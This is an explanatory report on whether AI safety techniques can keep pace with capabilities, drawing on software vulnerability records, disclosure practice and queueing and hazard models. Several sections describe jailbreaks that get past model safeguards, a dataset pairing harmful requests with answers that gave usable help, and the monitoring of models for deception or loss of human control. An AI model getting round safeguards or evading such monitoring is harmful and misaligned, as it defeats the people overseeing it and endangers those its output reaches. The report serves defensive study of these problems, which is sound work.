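# Whether AI safety techniques can keep pace with AI capabilities: evidence from software vulnerabilities

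## The question, and the life of a software vulnerability

AI safety techniques are methods for keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. They include ways of training a model, filters on its input and output text, monitoring during use, and tests before release. AI capabilities are the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. Both improve from year to year. The question is whether the techniques can improve as fast as the capabilities, or whether each generation of systems will be harder to keep safe than the one before.

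Researchers often measure growth in AI capabilities by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time human experts need. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes in early 2025. A year later, they could complete some that take about half an hour. If growth is exponential, a threefold rise in twelve months means a doubling time, the period in which the time horizon doubles, of between seven and eight months.

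Progress in safety techniques is harder to measure on a single scale. Bengio and colleagues judge that methods of managing AI risk are improving but insufficient, and that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited. In PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the project, called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

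Software security is a similar but older contest, with decades of dated records. Attackers look for flaws in programs, while defenders look for the same flaws and repair them. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for such flaws, has taken reports since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). The main public catalogue opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. By June 2026 it held 359,627, according to *PoCEvolve* (2026), a study of what can be learned about flaws from their published repairs. AI safeguards have no such archive, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outsiders cannot see how quickly AI companies respond to reports.

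A second reason to look at software is that AI systems have been finding vulnerabilities in real programs since 2024, as *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) documents. Software security records therefore contain direct evidence of some effects of growing AI capabilities, as well as offering an analogy.

### One vulnerability from beginning to end

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. For example, Pixmill, an imaginary free program that shrinks photographs for websites, fails to check whether a picture fits into the memory reserved for it.

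| Date | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2019 | Introduction | Pixmill's maker ships a version that contains the flaw |
| 12 January 2026 | Discovery | A security researcher finds the flaw |
| 15 January 2026 | Report | The researcher tells the maker in private |
| 16 March 2026 | Patch | The maker releases a corrected version |
| 30 March 2026 | Publication | A public catalogue entry describes the flaw |
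| 6 April 2026 | Attack | An intruder breaks into a server that still runs the old version |
| 24 June 2026 | Installation | A hospital updates its own server |

For almost seven years, the flaw is present on every machine that runs Pixmill, and nobody knows about it. It belongs to a large class, or group of vulnerabilities with a common cause, in this case memory-handling errors. Most newly found flaws are variants of known patterns, and new classes are rare, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

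The researcher then follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker first and publishing only after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Pixmill's maker has until 15 April. As Lbath and colleagues explain, this practice assumes that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw while the maker works on it, because discovery is scarce. Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, breaks that assumption.

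Pixmill's time to fix, from report to patch, is 60 days. A patch is a change to the software meant to remove the vulnerability. CSET warns against patches that block one way of exploiting a flaw but leave its root cause in place, since attackers can then exploit it another way. The backlog is all the vulnerabilities that have been reported to makers but not yet fixed, and it grows whenever reports arrive faster than makers release patches.

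Two weeks after the patch, Pixmill's flaw receives a CVE record. The CVE Program's *Terminology* describes this as the data attached to a unique identifier, which lets people discussing a flaw be sure they mean the same one. More than 400 organisations in 40 countries issue these records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. The patch usually comes first. *PoCEvolve* examined 26,803 records with a retrievable fix on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and in 97.1% of them the fix was there before the record appeared. During that gap, a skilled reader can learn about the flaw from the fix, while most users have not yet heard that they need it.

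The time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's patch or disclosure to the first observed attack. Here that attack came on 6 April, 21 days after Pixmill's patch and 7 days after the CVE record, so a time to exploit means little unless its source states which starting date it uses.

A patch protects a machine only once someone has installed it. The hospital's time to deploy, from the patch's release to its installation, is 100 days, and attackers are already using the flaw for the last 79 of them. For the hospital, the flaw is an n-day, a vulnerability that is public or patched but still present on machines that nobody has updated. Often a patch has to pass through several organizations or teams before it can be installed. *Aftershock* (2026) studies flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on which Android phones run. It measures the delay from when the kernel's developers make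 a fix to when the fix reaches Android's common version of the kernel and the software releases for particular phones. It calls this delay the "n-day exposure window".

### Other orders, and the advantage of finding a flaw first

Pixmill's timeline is orderly, but *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) found that only the first three steps must happen in order. A flaw must exist before someone can discover it, and someone must discover it before revealing it to anyone else. After that, wide publicity, a fix and a ready-made attack tool can come in any order.

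One of their real cases concerns phf, a small program included with two common web server packages. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on a mailing list on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations had issued instructions for correcting it. A tool that automated the attack appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply only in August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998. Many servers still lacked the correction during that time. Arbaugh and colleagues acknowledge that the counts depend on victims who chose to report, so the true number of break-ins was probably higher and their timing is less certain than the dates suggest.

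Pixmill's story changes more if a criminal finds the flaw first. Suppose the attacks begin on 1 December 2025, and the owner of a damaged server works out the cause and reports it on 15 January. The maker again needs 60 days to release a patch. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is available, and the time to exploit, counted from the patch, is minus 105 days. The maker does not know about the flaw for the first 45 of those days and spends the other 60 preparing the patch.

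Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares flaws found by well-meaning researchers with flaws found by attackers. When a researcher finds the flaw, attacks start only after publication. When an attacker finds it, the damage after publication comes on top of the damage from an earlier period of private exploitation, when only a small circle knows about the flaw and uses it. The advantage of finding a flaw first is the value of that private period, when the attacker faces no patch or warning and can go after the most valuable machines.

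This does not mean that most attacks happen in secret. Rescorla thinks intrusions are almost certainly less frequent during the private period than at the later peak, because so few attackers know of the flaw. Adding the two periods together probably also overstates the difference, because owners patch faster when they hear of attacks, and some of those who attack just after publication already knew of the flaw. Whether a researcher does good by reporting a flaw then depends on how likely an attacker was to rediscover it, which is an empirical question.

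### Safety techniques, safeguards, jailbreaks and open-weight models

A safety technique is any method meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a wide range, including removing dangerous material from the data a model learns from and training the model on human ratings of its answers. Once the model is in use, developers can monitor its written reasoning for signs of deception or run it in a sandbox, which limits what it can affect. Some of these techniques guard against human attackers who want to misuse a model, while others guard against a model that itself acts against its developer's wishes.

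In this comparison with software, "safeguards" means only the safety techniques meant to stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, and may also add filters that check each request and answer. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers increasingly combine several, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. It is universal if it works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or computer intrusion, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak that unlocks one answer. Developers respond by training the model, or the filter, on examples of the jailbreak. They can only train against failures they have already seen, and Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a "cat and mouse" game in which developers update their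 models against known attacks and attackers look for new ones.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight models. The company behind a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can give every user a new safeguard at once. The maker of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies or ensure that users update them. Users can also alter their copies, and can remove the safeguards much more easily than they could from a closed model.

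### A proposed correspondence

Several groups have suggested that safeguards fail and recover much as software does. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute compared programmes that pay outsiders to find ways around safeguards with the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. The agencies' own piece, the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, makes the same link in its title, and its stated subject is how far cyber security methods can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and want the whole system of software disclosure: private reports, a limited period of silence while the company makes a fix, an independent clearing house, and published figures on how long each model takes to fix.

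AI safety researchers already use the word "patch", borrowed from software. *PatchBench* (2026) collects jailbreak failures for researchers who try to patch a model by changing its internal workings after training. Each item pairs a harmful request with a real answer in which a particular model gave usable help. The researchers then check whether the repair has damaged the model's behaviour on related requests, much as a software maker checks that a patch has not broken something else.

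The hypothesis rests on three comparisons. The first is between a jailbreak and a software flaw. (Strictly, the jailbreak is the attack and the weakness it exposes is the flaw, but people in the field use one word for both.) The second is between a retrained filter or model and a patch. The third is between updating the model people use and installing the patch, so an outdated copy of an open-weight model would be the counterpart of the hospital's server. If all three comparisons hold, then time to fix, time to deploy and time to exploit apply to AI safeguards too, and decades of experience with software become relevant to them.

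Google disputes the practical conclusion. It has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Tests can at least partly settle their disagreement about the second link, which is whether a jailbreak is a separate fault that a developer can remove or a symptom of a problem throughout the model.

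### What the different kinds of evidence can contribute

Mathematical models of attack and defence assume rates at which flaws are found, fixed and exploited. They can define "keeping pace" precisely, and it has more than one meaning, but they cannot show what the real rates are. Studies that follow a single program for many years can show whether fixing flaws ever begins to reduce the number that remain.

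Lbath and colleagues use public records to measure time to fix and time to attack. For time to fix, they use the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to software makers and publishes when it reported each flaw and when the fix came out. For time to attack, they use the list kept by CISA, the American cyber security agency, which adds a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Both sources miss attacks that nobody noticed, and few records name the tool used to find a flaw, so they are weak evidence of how much difference AI has made. The jump in reported vulnerabilities during 2026 helps answer the narrower question of what happens to repair when discovery suddenly speeds up.

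Controlled tests have AI systems attack or repair chosen software under the same conditions. This separates what the systems can do from what companies and criminals have so far done with them. The chosen software may be tidier than software in real use, or easier to attack or repair. Measurements of the effort needed to break AI safeguards are the most direct evidence on whether safety techniques can keep pace with capabilities, but they cover far fewer years than the record of software vulnerabilities.

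## Models of the race between attack and defence

### Three meanings of keeping pace

Defence can keep pace with attack in at least three senses. The gap between them can stay constant, with defence the same number of points behind. The ratio can stay constant, with both sides growing by the same percentage. Or expected harm can stay constant, however either side's abilities change. Security writers use the related phrase "offense-defense balance" just as loosely. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), it can refer to spending, the extent of damage, or difficulty and efficiency.

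Suppose attack scores 20 and defence 10 on some common scale, and a year later the scores are 40 and 20. The ratio is still two to one, but the gap has doubled. Harm can follow neither the ratio nor the gap. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. If the chance of success depends only on the ratio, it might stay at 10%. But if better tools let attackers make 3,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, successful attacks rise from 100 to 300. To keep harm where it was, defenders would have to improve faster than the attackers and cut the success rate to about 3%.

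Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the first sense as an equation. They define the gap as AI capability minus control, where control means the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. It follows that:

*rate of change of the gap = growth in capability − growth in control*

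This is true of any two quantities by definition, so it is no evidence that either is growing faster. The comparison is also meaningless unless both quantities are in the same unit. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete rises from 10 to 30 minutes, while a filter goes from blocking 80% of attacks to blocking 90%. Capability has gained 20 and control 10, so the gap has widened by 10. If task length is measured in hours instead, capability has gained only a third of a point and the gap has narrowed by almost 10. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that converting both measures to a scale from 0 to 1 does not help, because the result still depends on the choice of scale. Capability has to be expressed as the demand it places on a particular safeguard. One candidate unit is hours of expert effort, which would allow a comparison between the hours needed to defeat a safeguard and the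 hours an AI system can supply.

Even with a shared unit, knowing whether the gap is widening or narrowing is not enough to tell whether a system is safe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the gap may stay within a safe margin for some time as it widens, or still be too wide as it narrows.

### Growth rates and head starts

A defence can grow faster than the capability it faces and still be behind for years. If capability starts 8 times ahead and doubles every 6 months, a defence that doubles every 4 months takes 3 years to catch up.

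| Months | Capability | Defence | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| 24 | 128 | 64 | 2 | 64 |
| 36 | 512 | 512 | 1 | 0 |

If capability starts at 8 times the level of defence, it leads by three doublings. Defence doubles three times a year and capability twice, so defence recovers one doubling a year and draws level after 36 months. The ratio of capability to defence falls throughout, but the absolute gap between them widens for about 29 months before closing in the last seven. For most of the period, an observer who tracks the gap would therefore conclude that defence is losing, while one who tracks the ratio would conclude that it is catching up.

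The time defence takes to draw level is very sensitive to the doubling times. If defence doubles every 5 months instead of every 4, it takes 90 months instead of 36. Halving the initial lead to 4 matters less, cutting the time from 36 months to 24.

Three AI companies' safety rules promise extra precautions if AI speeds up AI research past a certain threshold, and Anterola and colleagues compare those thresholds. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

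The first two both yield one extra year of progress. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of five times the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's models rose from 145 to 161 on the company's own version of the index in the 134 days up to the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of about 16.

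A different baseline would change the result. Anterola and colleagues want the baseline period fixed, because a trend line updated with recent progress would rise along with it, and steady acceleration might never cross the threshold. The measure is also backward-looking, since the progress that produced a model came before that model could help with research. Finally, the index contains no information about safety techniques. Capabilities progress at five times the trend would be less alarming if safety techniques had also sped up fivefold.

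### Queues of unfixed vulnerabilities

Reports and repairs of software vulnerabilities can both naturally be measured in vulnerabilities per week. Reported vulnerabilities wait in a queue until the software's maker fixes them, so the backlog is stable only if new ones are reported more slowly than the maker can fix them.

Suppose a software maker can fix 50 vulnerabilities a week and receives reports of 40. The backlog rises in busy weeks and falls in quiet ones, but does not grow in the long run. If reports arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time, the average time from report to fix is one divided by the spare capacity. Here the spare capacity is 50 minus 40, or 10 a week, so the average time is a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours. At 49 reports a week, the average time is a week.

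If reports double to 80 a week while capacity stays at 50, the backlog grows by 30 a week, or 1,560 a year. A report that arrives at the end of that year waits 31 weeks, compared with hours before the doubling, and the delay keeps growing without limit. Doubling capacity as well, to 100, would stop the backlog from growing and halve the original delay, because spare capacity would rise from 10 reports a week to 20.

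*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) accounts for the fact that the number of reports depends on how many flaws remain to be found. In the model, each computer system in an organisation has a pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities. New code and changed settings add to the pool, while discovery and redesign shrink it. AI multiplies the speed of discovery by some factor. A fraction of the discoveries need action, and these join a repair queue with limited capacity.

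Faghani derives two stability conditions from this. In the short run, the backlog stays under control if the acceleration factor is below a critical value, which is repair capacity divided by the number of reports that would arrive without AI. In the long run, the average number of reports arriving must stay below average repair capacity.

The two conditions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 vulnerabilities, all of which need repair, and searchers normally find 1% of them a week. That makes 10 reports a week against a repair capacity of 50 a week, so the critical factor is 5. If AI speeds up discovery eightfold, 80 reports arrive in the first week and a backlog forms. But if nobody adds new vulnerabilities, the pool shrinks and fewer reports arrive each week. The backlog peaks at about 80 in the sixth week and is gone by the thirteenth.

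If programmers add 60 new vulnerabilities a week, discovery eventually settles at 60 a week too, and the backlog grows by 10 a week indefinitely. The same would happen without AI, but later, after the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities had grown to several thousand. In the long run, whether the backlog keeps growing depends on how fast programmers introduce flaws compared with how fast they can repair them. Faster discovery mainly affects how soon that growth begins.

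The pool of vulnerabilities may also be too large to exhaust, depending on who is searching. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the rate of discovery as falling with a power of the time spent searching. For fuzzing, an automated method that runs a program on many varied inputs to make it crash, the exponent is 3, so each doubling of search time cuts the rate to an eighth, and the total the method can ever find is finite. For groups of human researchers the exponent is about 0.4, so the rate falls only to about a quarter when search time increases 32-fold, and the total has no limit in the model.

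Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster fuzzing would help defenders, who could find every vulnerability it can detect before releasing the program. They also conclude that a more inventive searcher might do harm, because it would keep finding vulnerabilities at a steady rate long after release. Their two exponents come from data on simple fuzzing programs and human researchers, so neither describes current AI. An AI searcher with an exponent above 1 would reverse their conclusion about inventive searchers.

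Faghani adds three ways a backlog does damage. Overloaded staff sort reports badly, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. And an intruder who has entered one system can move to others, more easily if those have backlogs too. An intrusion dies out if staff isolate compromised systems faster than the intruder spreads, but a growing backlog can let the intruder spread faster than staff isolate them.

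Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with vulnerabilities discovered at up to ten times the normal speed. Backlogs and risk both rose with the speed of discovery. The risk score weights each compromised system by its importance. The most detailed results are for discovery at eight times the normal speed in a network where a few hubs connect to many other systems.

| Response | Backlog per system | Risk score |
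|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.657 |
| Weaken connections between systems by 60% | 0.88 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.623 |

In Faghani's figures for networks of this kind, faster repair accounts for most of the reduction in risk and weakening connections adds a little more, although Faghani favours weakening connections in the paper's abstract. The ranking could change depending on how strongly a system's backlog is assumed to affect an intruder's chance of spreading to it. Faghani says the strength of this effect is unobservable in most organisations and varies it as a test. All the numbers are synthetic, so the simulation illustrates how a backlog could turn into risk but doesn't estimate how often it does.

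### Attackers who speed up too

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue. Each one leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. The paper then examines what happens if AI makes the arrival of vulnerabilities, the attacks and the repairs all four times as fast.

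Multiplying every rate by four leaves the ratios between them and the typical backlog unchanged, but exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. This is because four times as many vulnerabilities arrive and each is as likely as before to end in an attack. If only arrivals and attacks speed up, the backlog grows and exploits reach 13.23 per unit of time.

Some of these figures look too low. In the first case, 5 vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5, so in the long run at least 2.5 must be exploited. The same arithmetic gives at least 17.5 in the last case. But the fourfold rise does not depend on the exact starting figure.

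This result depends on vulnerabilities arriving four times as fast. If AI sped up only attack and repair, defenders could patch 10 vulnerabilities for every 5 that arrived, and few would remain to exploit. Yun and colleagues show the effect of such a margin in another example, where 100 vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time. Doubling patching capacity from 100 to 200 cuts the number of exploits from 6.79 to 0.29.

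These calculations also assume that very long repairs are rare. Yun and colleagues tested this on 4,410 vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long repairs were much more common than in the simple model. A few old vulnerabilities can therefore keep a backlog high long after the average repair has become quick.

Several attackers can also exploit the same flaw. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this case by assuming that each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, then exploits it and leaves. Meanwhile, the defender has to discover the flaw and get it through the repair queue. In this model, the average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare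 repair capacity.

In the starting example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare repair capacity is 0.20. A flaw is exploited an average of 34 times before it is patched. Doubling the abilities of both sides raises discovery to 0.50 and spare repair capacity to 1.20, but it also raises the crowd's growth to 0.55, and the average number of exploits becomes unbounded. The average has no limit because a few flaws stay unfixed for a very long time and attract so many exploits, although the number for any single flaw is still finite.

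Growth more than triples because it is the rate at which attackers arrive minus the rate at which they leave. These rates start at 0.40 and 0.25. Cosandal and colleagues double the arrival rate and hold the leaving rate fixed, which raises growth from 0.15 to 0.55. But attackers leave when they complete an exploit, so faster attackers might well leave sooner. If the leaving rate also doubled, growth would be 0.30, and the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, fewer than at the start. The alarming result therefore depends on the debatable assumption that the leaving rate stays fixed. It also requires that attackers never lose interest in a flaw. In a second version of the model, where interest fades with time, the average stays finite.

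In both versions, a defender with a fixed budget for discovery and repair does best to split it so that the discovery rate equals the spare repair capacity. Spending more on the faster of the two does little good because the slower one limits how quickly the defender can fix vulnerabilities.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) differs from the models above in that the attacker reacts to the quality of the defence. The defender first commits to a level of testing and response. The attacker sees this, decides how much effort to put into searching for the same flaw, and pays for that effort in advance. If both search at the same rate, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. If the defender searches three times as fast, the attacker's chance falls to a quarter. As that chance falls, the likely reward eventually no longer covers the cost of searching,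 so a better defence can reduce the number of attacks as well as their success rate. Cheap AI labour has the opposite effect because it lowers the cost of the attacker's effort. The outcome depends on what an attack costs compared with what it earns, which models with fixed rates of attack leave out.

### Exposure after the patch

In the simplest model of patching, the share of machines still unpatched decays exponentially. If owners patch half the remaining machines every 30 days, that share after *t* days is one half to the power *t*/30.

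| Days after the patch | Share of machines still open |
|---|---|
| 5 | 89% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 90 | 12.5% |

If an attacker needs 60 days to exploit the flaw, a quarter of the machines are still vulnerable by then, compared with 89% if the attacker needs 5 days. To reduce that 89% to a quarter, owners would have to install patches twelve times as fast, patching half of the remaining machines every two and a half days.

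A shorter time to exploit can therefore cancel the benefit of a faster patch. Suppose a maker used to release a patch 10 days after disclosure, and attacks began 60 days after that. With AI, the maker now releases the patch on the day of disclosure, and attacks begin on day 5. The patch comes 10 days sooner, yet attackers find more than three times as many unpatched machines. Faghani uses a simpler measure for a single system, the time to repair minus the time to exploit. If the time to repair falls from 60 days to 30 and the time to exploit falls from 40 to 10, the system is still exposed for 20 days.

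Lohn and Jackson fitted a similar model to older data. About 80% of vulnerabilities had a patch before disclosure, and about half had a working exploit within 50 days. After 100 days, only about half of machines had installed patches for half of the vulnerabilities. Software makers were already releasing patches quickly, so the main delay was in owners installing them. In the model, installing patches five times as fast reduces the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about a quarter.

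CSET's one-page summary *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* reports that if AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without that ability. Faster patch writing would save little time because most patches are ready already, but instant exploits would take away the weeks that owners now have to install them.

The model's result would change most if owners installed updates faster, but it would also change if some machines never updated. If the number of vulnerable machines halves every 30 days, only one in a thousand is still vulnerable after 300 days. If a tenth of owners never install anything, a tenth of machines are still vulnerable then, however quickly the others update.

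### Safety research and later hazards

A patch usually removes one flaw from one program. AI safety research might do more, because a method for aligning or monitoring one model may also work on its successors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this idea with an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability.

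Gan measures danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it has not happened yet. The formula is:

*hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

State hazard is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan measures the stock of safety knowledge, *S*, in units such that adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard.

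This provides the common unit missing from the gap equation. If state hazard is the only danger, the hazard's growth rate equals the growth rate of unprotected danger minus the monthly addition to *S*. Safety keeps pace, in the sense that expected harm stays constant, if research halves the hazard as often as rising capability doubles it.

Gan bases the model's numbers on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that a regime of outside risk assessors would cut that chance to 40%. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later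 hazard. Halving the hazard takes about eight months, or 2.9 months if all computing power goes into safety.

Suppose a regulator wants to cap the hazard at about 5% a month. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety research. If the regulator also allows at most 12 months of delay, the company has 30 months in total. No policy can then meet both limits if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. Gan finds a policy that meets both if it is at least 0.69 times as productive, but does not determine whether one exists between 0.57 and 0.69.

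The effect of slowing down depends on how much is learned in the extra time. A month's pause reduces the total hazard by the knowledge gained times the hazard still to come, but adds a month of the current model's state hazard. Early in the scenario the reduction is much larger than the addition, because the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. At the usual level of safety effort, a pause no longer reduces the total hazard after month 15.9, because the current model is dangerous by then and little hazard remains to reduce.

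If safety research produces nothing, slower progress raises the chance of catastrophe, because the step hazard is the same at any speed but the company spends longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's example, restricting capability research to stretch the 18 months to 30 raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points. An early pause is an exception, because computing power keeps growing while the company waits, and the company then moves through the dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed, and Gan notes that rapid catching up could be more dangerous than this.

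Most of these answers depend on the productivity of safety research, which Gan says nobody has measured in units of hazard. The 8.3% was fitted to one group's judgment about a regime that does not exist. The 75% is also disputed, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. A lower starting figure would not change the 0.57, because Gan sets the cap in proportion to the hazard.

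Another unmeasured input is how well knowledge from old models applies to new ones. In Gan's main case, that knowledge keeps its full value, and the best time to start a long pause is at the beginning. If half of it becomes useless during the scenario, while research on stronger models becomes three times as productive, the best time to start moves to month 9.2. The same 12-month pause then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%.

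## Long-run studies of whether fixing vulnerabilities makes software safer

In the queue models, the long-run outcome depends on how many vulnerabilities a program still contains and how quickly programmers add more. Researchers have tried to measure both since 2004. Defenders who keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities will eventually get ahead if this uses up the supply, but if the supply is practically endless, each patch leaves attackers with almost as many as before.

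### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla started the debate by asking whether searching for flaws does any measurable good. Publishing a flaw does immediate harm by helping attackers break into unpatched machines. Searching can make up for this harm by leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find later, or by removing particular flaws they were about to find.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and considers keeping quiet. If nobody else ever finds it, silence costs nothing. If an attacker finds it, private attacks come before the public ones. Disclosure therefore reduces expected harm only if:

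*chance of rediscovery × (harm from private attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks*

If the chance of rediscovery is 10%, private attacks would have to do more than nine times as much harm as public ones.

Rescorla argued that the chance of rediscovery depends on how many flaws a program has. If people find flaws in random order, the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is at most the share of all flaws found during the program's life. If a program has 100,000 flaws and people only ever find 100, that chance is at most one in a thousand, and fixing those 100 hardly makes the program safer. Evidence that the supply of flaws is not shrinking would therefore count against both possible benefits of searching for them.

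Rescorla took his data from the 2003 edition of ICAT, an index of published vulnerabilities run by the American standards agency NIST. He selected the programs with the most recorded flaws and dated each flaw's introduction by the release of the earliest affected version, which left 1,391 usable flaws. In one test, he followed four releases and looked for a trend in the number of flaws found per quarter.

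| Release | Date | Flaws found | Change per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if the true rate were constant. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all four p-values are well above that. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. The results were similar for severe flaws alone.

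Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The estimated trend was downward in three of the four releases, and Red Hat's was steep for a program that averaged about five reports a quarter. With so few reports, the test could easily have missed a real decline.

Pooling all 1,391 flaws produced a falling curve, but the curve exaggerates how fast flaws were being depleted. The records mostly covered 1997 to 2002, so they could not include five-year-old flaws in a program released in 2000. Rescorla used the curve anyway, as the best case for the argument that flaws were being depleted. It implies that searchers find half of the remaining flaws in about 2.8 years, although the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.

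Even in this best case, Rescorla saw no net benefit from disclosure. If every flaw eventually becomes public, silence postpones the harm, and economists usually count harm as 3% to 12% smaller for each year of delay. At 3%, disclosure is worthwhile only if an attacker's discovery does at least 12% more harm than a researcher's. At 12%, it must do at least 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the difference was even 10%, partly because of a claim that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. A later study of zero-day attacks, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that they lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, which suggests that private attacks are considerably more harmful than Rescorla assumed.

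Rescorla found no sign in the data that searching for vulnerabilities brought a benefit large enough to justify the effort, though he did not call the search useless. He suggested moving some of that effort into user education, better ways of responding to flaws and faster patching. His argument covered only the routine publication of new examples of known classes of vulnerability, so research into new classes or general defences might still be worthwhile.

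### Objections and the first replies

In 2005, Ozment objected to both the data and the assumption of random order in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. ICAT often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, because people who report a flaw seldom test old ones. Its publication dates could be wrong by months, and it lacked many flaws from before 1999. Rescorla had acknowledged most of these problems and pointed out that the missing old versions make flaws look younger, which biases the results towards finding depletion. But inaccurate dates can also hide a real trend.

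Flaws are also not found in random order, because searchers use similar tools and concentrate on the same security-critical parts of a program. When someone discovers a new class of vulnerability, others rush to look for more examples. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images. A program could therefore have an enormous supply of obscure flaws and a few obvious ones that several people find. In that case, rediscovery could be common even if the total supply of flaws never shrank. Rescorla's paper had already allowed for this possibility.

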